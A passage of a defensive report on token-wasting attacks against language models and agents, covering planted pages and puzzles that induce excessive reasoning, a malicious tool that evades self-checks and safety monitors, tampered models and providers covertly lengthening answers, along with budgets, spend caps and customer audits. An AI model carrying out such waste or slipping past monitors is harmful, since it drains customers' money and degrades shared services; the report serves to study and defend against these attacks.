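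**SB 53** is even further from covering these cases. Its critical safety incidents include death or injury after the theft of a model's parameters, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon. Wasting tokens isn't one of those kinds, and at $15,200 a day, one company would take about 180 years to lose $1 billion.

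Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone may also report a vulnerability voluntarily to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, or to a national response team, so a finder in Europe has somewhere else to turn if a developer doesn't answer. But a company can't rely on the finder's report to meet its own duties. Longpre and colleagues point out that FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for specific regulators, so a developer that learns of a live attack through it still has to file its own notice.

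## What counts as a fix, and who pays for the waste?

In Report B, a planted page makes strangers' agents use 20 times the usual number of tokens. A developer that receives this report can block the text on that page, train its model to ignore pointless work, or limit how many tokens any job may use. Only a limit lets the developer tell customers the most they can lose, but it also stops some legitimate work.

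### Blocking prompts and changing the model

Blocking one text is quick and worth doing while the page is live, but a copycat can get past the block by writing a different puzzle. General filters have caught mostly older attacks. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural wording with an AI judge that looked for attempts to cause excessive reasoning. Together they raised no false alarms on two sets of ordinary questions and caught every prompt from two older methods, but they caught only 0.2% of the researchers' own prompts. Adding another judge that read the first 2,000 tokens of each answer raised the catch rate for those prompts to 1.6%.

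Monitors did little better against the malicious tool that Zhou and colleagues built. They asked the model to check its own behaviour, and separately ran safety models on the full record of each job. Each method detected the tool less than 3% of the time, although both often detected simpler planted puzzles. The safety models check for harmful content, and a tool that requires long, dull input contains none.

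*Inducing Overthink* (2026) suggests training models on questions with missing or contradictory information, so that they learn to ask for clarification or give up, but it doesn't test this. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to correct a model while it runs. Their software tracks how the model divides its attention between the question and its own earlier output, and classifies the reasoning as normal, excessive or looping with about 90% accuracy. When it detects excessive or looping reasoning, it shifts the model's attention back towards the normal pattern.

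Across five models, the share of test prompts that ended in a loop fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, and average accuracy on ordinary questions rose by four percentage points. The software can also act before a loop starts. On questions that lacked a necessary fact, its detection confidence reached 50% after about 450 tokens, while repetition began after about 4,450. Waiting for 90% confidence would avoid some false alarms, but with another attack, confidence reached 90% about 900 tokens after the loop had started.

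More than a quarter of the prompts still caused loops, so a developer using this method would still need a limit. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so only whoever runs the model can use it.

### Limits on one answer

The simplest limit is a cap on answer length, including hidden reasoning. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, where one request in ten was hostile, lowering the cap from 32,000 tokens to 8,000 cut the attackers' share of computing time from 64% to 43%. Honest customers, at the lower cap, still lost about a third of their throughput.

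Li and colleagues attacked a weak four-card server, where capping answers at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. Only a cap of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, kept the server stable. Few customers would accept answers that short, so an operator in that position needs a better server or a different kind of limit.

### Limits on a whole job

An agent gives many answers during a job, so Report B needs a budget for the job as a whole. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe one that the agent can't change:

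1. Trusted software outside the agent splits the job into fixed subtasks, sets a total budget and keeps part of it in reserve.
2. Each subtask gets a single allowance, based on what honest tasks of the same kind have used. Retrying doesn't renew it.
3. Before each call to the model, the software adds the input tokens to the longest answer the model could give. If the sum is more than the remaining allowance, it refuses the call.
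4. After the call, it deducts the tokens actually used and returns the rest.
5. If a subtask runs out, the software may restart it from the last confirmed result, but only a limited number of times and only with the reserve.

The third step makes the limit reliable. Suppose 40,000 tokens remain and the agent tries to send 30,000 tokens of input and allow an answer of up to 16,000. The software blocks the call because the total could reach 46,000. A system that checked usage only afterwards would let this call through, and could let through ten more at the same time.

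Chen and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks. The table gives their results for one Qwen model at the strongest level of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without the budget | With the budget | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge tool results | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 percentage points fewer |
| Junk text that stays in the agent's context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 43%, down from 57% |
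| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 48%, up from 43% |

Without an attack, the agent completed 76% of tasks with or without the budget, and token use rose by only 0.2% with it. Success fell by five points on retail tasks but rose by ten on airline tasks. The junk-text result is more worrying because the attacker still did damage: the budget saved 22.5% of the tokens, but the agent finished many fewer jobs.

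Limiting tool calls cuts costs by a larger proportion than it cuts calls. In the earlier example of an agent that keeps checking a background process, stopping after 20 checks instead of 200 reduces the cost of re-read input from $32 to $0.34.

Software can also stop an agent that repeats the same call without making progress. But an agent waiting for a slow process to finish looks the same, so a strict rule would break legitimate jobs. It would be better to pause the agent and have ordinary software wake it when the process is done, so that waiting uses no tokens.

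Attackers can adapt to any of these limits. Zhou and colleagues found that token caps and tool-call limits bounded the worst case, but the malicious tool usually still worked and used as much of the allowance as it could. A developer should therefore assume that an attacked job will cost as much as the limits allow.

### Limits on customers and shared servers

Fixing the problem in Report C, in which short prompts slow a shared service, requires limits that apply to each customer. A limit on tokens per minute is much better than one on requests, but it doesn't account for the extra work that later tokens in a long conversation take. Limits could account for this work by counting each customer's processor time and memory.

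The server can also share its time more fairly. Li and colleagues let each request generate 1,024 tokens and then sent it to the back of the queue. An ordinary 300-token answer finishes in its first turn, while a 32,000-token answer needs 32 turns. This protected the service against a single attacker, whereas the repetition detector had failed on the same server and slowed it even before the attack took hold. However, taking turns made honest customers with long tasks, such as mathematical problems, wait between turns.

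Several attackers could still congest the queue. If the server gives every active account an equal share, an attacker with one account among 20 honest customers gets less than 5% of the server's time, but an attacker with 50 accounts gets 71%. Limits on opening accounts are therefore part of the fix for Report C.

*PD³F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a reputation score based on running time, memory and the length of inputs and outputs. Users with low scores wait longer, and the server makes their long answers more likely to stop. The method detected three older attacks almost perfectly, and under attack it served honest users at more than four times the rate of a first-come, first-served queue.

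The results without an attack were less consistent. Honest users of a small Llama model got 17% more throughput than with the ordinary queue, but users of the 70-billion-parameter version got 40% less. Zhang and colleagues say the system preserves normal performance, which is hard to accept for the larger model. Operators should test such a system on their own traffic before leaving it on permanently.

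Defences also use resources. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a study of services that charge agents per request, measured a defence that cut reasoning costs by 47%. The defence added 28 milliseconds of delay, reduced throughput by 8.3% and raised blockchain transaction fees by 29.5%.

### Alerts and spending stops

An alert doesn't interrupt honest users, but someone has to read it. A hard stop works even when no one is on duty, but it also blocks honest work. Google now offers both. According to heise online's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs*, Google's spend caps first issue a warning and then pause requests, leaving the customer's other resources intact. Administrators get an email when the cap takes effect, and service resumes at the start of the next budget period, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

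Google also sets a maximum monthly spend for each billing account. In April 2026 it was $250 on the lowest paid tier and $2,000 on the next. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says this maximum is separate from any cap the customer chooses. Small customers therefore know the largest monthly bill they could face, even if they never change a setting.

The stop isn't immediate. G-gen's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026), a guide from a Japanese cloud company, warns that Google charges as usual for usage above the cap during the delay. It advises customers to set the cap somewhat below their true limit. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's forum, a developer put the delay at about ten minutes and feared charges of thousands of dollars. Only customers with high rate limits could run up that much in ten minutes. At $40 per million output tokens,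 spending even $1,000 in that time takes 2.5 million tokens a minute, 25 times what Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows.

Stops can also trigger too early. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), another forum post, a customer reports that Google blocked their project for about 15 hours when they had spent only ¥9,089 of their ¥20,000 cap.

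According to Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026), OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in the year and restored them on 22 July, while AWS can cap a single run on Bedrock, its service for renting models. A cap on a single run suits Report B better because it stops one runaway job without stopping the company's other agents.

The next table sets out what each limit does for the three reports.

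| Limit | Report A: own session | Report B: planted page | Report C: shared slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each answer | Ends the session sooner | Weak if the agent takes many steps | Reduces the harm |
| Token budget for each job | Bounds the cost | Bounds the loss, but the job may fail | Little help against many small jobs |
| Tokens or compute per customer | Protects free plans | Slows the loss, but may block the victim | Stops one account, not many |
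| Fair scheduling | Makes a long session slower | Doesn't reduce the bill | Protects others, except from many accounts |
| Loop and tool-call limits | Matter only for agents | Cut long chains of steps | Little effect on plain prompts |
| Alerts and spending stops | Cap the user's own bill | Cap the loss, then block the victim's agents | Stop a paying attacker, but late |

### Choosing a token cap

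Suppose a company logs 1,000 legitimate jobs and finds that 850 finish within 5,000 output tokens, 950 within 10,000, 988 within 20,000 and 998 within 40,000. Its agents run 10,000 jobs a day, and it pays Fable 5.2's price for output tokens.

| Cap per job | Honest jobs cut off | Honest jobs cut off per day | Highest possible output bill per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15% | 1,500 | $2,000 |
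| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | $4,000 |
| 20,000 | 1.2% | 120 | $8,000 |
| 40,000 | 0.2% | 20 | $16,000 |

The best cap depends on how much a failed job costs. If the company loses $2 each time, mostly in staff time, raising the cap from 10,000 to 20,000 saves 380 jobs a day, worth $760. But it also adds $4,000 to the bill on a day when an attack affects every job, so the higher cap is cheaper unless such attacks happen on more than 19% of days.

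Raising the cap from 20,000 to 40,000 saves only another $200 a day and adds $8,000 to the cost of a worst-case day. That is worthwhile only if the company expects fewer than about nine worst-case days a year. A company that couldn't survive a few $16,000 days should choose the lower cap anyway.

The agent could pause at the cap and ask a person for permission to continue, instead of ending the job. With a cap of 20,000, staff would normally get 120 requests a day, or about two hours' work at a minute each. If thousands arrived in one morning, staff would know something was wrong.

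The output cap limits only part of the bill. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens at each of 30 steps reads 1.5 million tokens in total. Without caching, that input costs $12, compared with 80 cents for 20,000 tokens of output. The company also needs a cap on input or on total cost.

One cap won't suit every kind of task either. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary retail task used about 93,000 tokens, including input, and a telecoms task about 277,000. A cap that comfortably fits the retail task would stop most telecoms tasks.

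The company should also recheck its log whenever it changes models. If a supplier had tampered with the new model, as Wang and colleagues did, to make it use 2.5 times as many tokens for the same text, a 20,000-token cap would allow only as much work as 8,000 tokens normally do, and between 5% and 15% of legitimate jobs would fail.

### When to close a report

A developer shouldn't close Report B just because the original page no longer works. It should retest with different puzzles, worded differently and hidden in different places, such as a web page, a code file and a tool's reply. If 30 varied prompts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If about 300 all fail, that upper limit drops to 1%.

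Staff should also run each prompt several times, because Li and colleagues found that their prompts didn't always reach the maximum length, even on the model they had designed them for. Running thirty prompts five times each, with a cap of 20,000 tokens per run, would cost at most $120 in output. The retest should include some long, legitimate jobs, because a fix that stops those replaces one harm with another.

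Testing a limit is easier than testing a trained change in behaviour because the developer doesn't have to anticipate every puzzle. It still has to check every way the system can use compute, including retries, simultaneous calls and agents that start other agents.

The developer should then state the most that one request or job can cost under the default settings, including input, hidden reasoning and tool fees. If the developer writes "No job can cost more than $2 unless you raise the limit" rather than "We have improved our safeguards," customers can see how much money is at risk and the finder can check the claim.

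If customers have to install an update or change a setting, the report should stay open until the developer has told them. Along with the details any customer warning needs, the notice should explain how to ask for a refund. For Report C, the developer should also repeat its load test and publish at least the result that matters to customers, such as the longest wait an ordinary user would face.

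### When to accept the risk

Some attacks cost less than their fixes. In the earlier estimate, a malicious page that only one request in a hundred reads costs the company $152 a day. A cap that cut each affected job from 40,000 tokens to 20,000 would save $80 of that, but it would also stop 120 honest jobs a day, at a cost of $240. The company would do better to set an alert and accept the loss until about 300 jobs a day are reading the page.

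This is reasonable because the company that accepts the risk also pays for it. A developer that accepts the risk in Report B is deciding that its customers should pay, so it should at least tell them and let them set a lower limit. With Report C, an operator can reasonably accept a short slowdown only where it would do users little harm.

A written acceptance should include a review date and the threshold for reopening the report, such as the 300 jobs in this example. Traffic to a page can grow quickly, and a new model may waste more tokens on the same text.

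### Who bears the loss

With a flat subscription, the seller pays for the extra computing and so has a direct reason to prevent waste. The seller may be the model's developer or, as in *OverServe*, a software company that rents the model from the developer.

With per-token billing, the developer may profit from the waste. If Report B adds $15,200 a day to a customer's bill and the extra tokens cost half their price to produce, the developer makes $7,600 more a day. Even when capacity is short, it doesn't lose money as long as the wasted tokens bring in as much as the requests they displace. Developers still have some reason to act, because a customer may demand a refund or leave, but only if they notice the larger bill.

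An organisation that hosts its own model pays for the hardware whether it is busy or idle. If its server is normally busy 40% of the time, an attack that doubles the work adds little cost beyond electricity. An attack that triples the work overloads the server, and the organisation has to turn users away or buy another machine. A tampered model has a similar effect that lasts until someone replaces the model.

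Refunds are a weak remedy when customers have to discover the waste and argue for their money. A better rule would make the developer pay for any tokens beyond a limit the customer sets. Like Amazon's decision to stop charging for rejected S3 requests, this would put the cost on the company that can prevent the waste. It would also avoid arguments about which tokens the job needed.

Google does the opposite by charging for spending during the delay. However, if that spending were free, some customers would set a very low cap and run as much work as possible before the stop took effect. A developer could prevent this by reserving tokens before each call, as *Bounded Autonomy* does, which would leave almost nothing to refund.

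### Can customers check the bill?

A customer who sees an unexpectedly large bill may not know whether it was caused by a planted page, a harder set of jobs or a billing mistake by the provider. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes an error in August 2025 that charged developers for image tokens they never generated.

A dishonest provider could also make a model write more than it needs to. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways to do this on four open models, including a hidden instruction to give longer explanations. Every method made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

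They also designed an audit that customers can run themselves. The customer sends each of 20 questions twice, once as written and once with a request for a longer answer. The request should make an honest service's answers noticeably longer, but it adds much less if the provider is already lengthening them. Each question scores one point for a small increase and two for none, and the audit flags the service if the three highest scores total at least three.

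On the open models, the audit raised an alarm in an average of 85.1% of trials, across cases where the provider inflated anything from none to all of its answers. With 50 questions, this average rose to 94.4%. The average false alarm rate stayed below 2%, although one model with an ordinary "helpful assistant" instruction had a rate of 7.3%.

Chen and colleagues then audited 15 services that resell access to OpenAI's GPT models and flagged seven. They say the flags don't prove that any of the seven deliberately inflated its answers, and the detailed scores support that caution. Six of the seven scored exactly three, the lowest score that triggers a flag. All four services offering the older GPT-4o mini scored zero, while seven of the 11 offering other models were flagged. The newer models may simply respond less to a request for more detail. The researchers could test this by auditing the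 same models through OpenAI itself.

The audit also assumes that customers can see every token they pay for and that the provider counts them correctly. It can't check hidden reasoning, which is where many of the extra tokens in Report B would be. It wouldn't find a planted page either, because it uses the customer's own questions. To find the page, the customer needs a log of the tokens billed for each step of a job and what the agent had read just before it.
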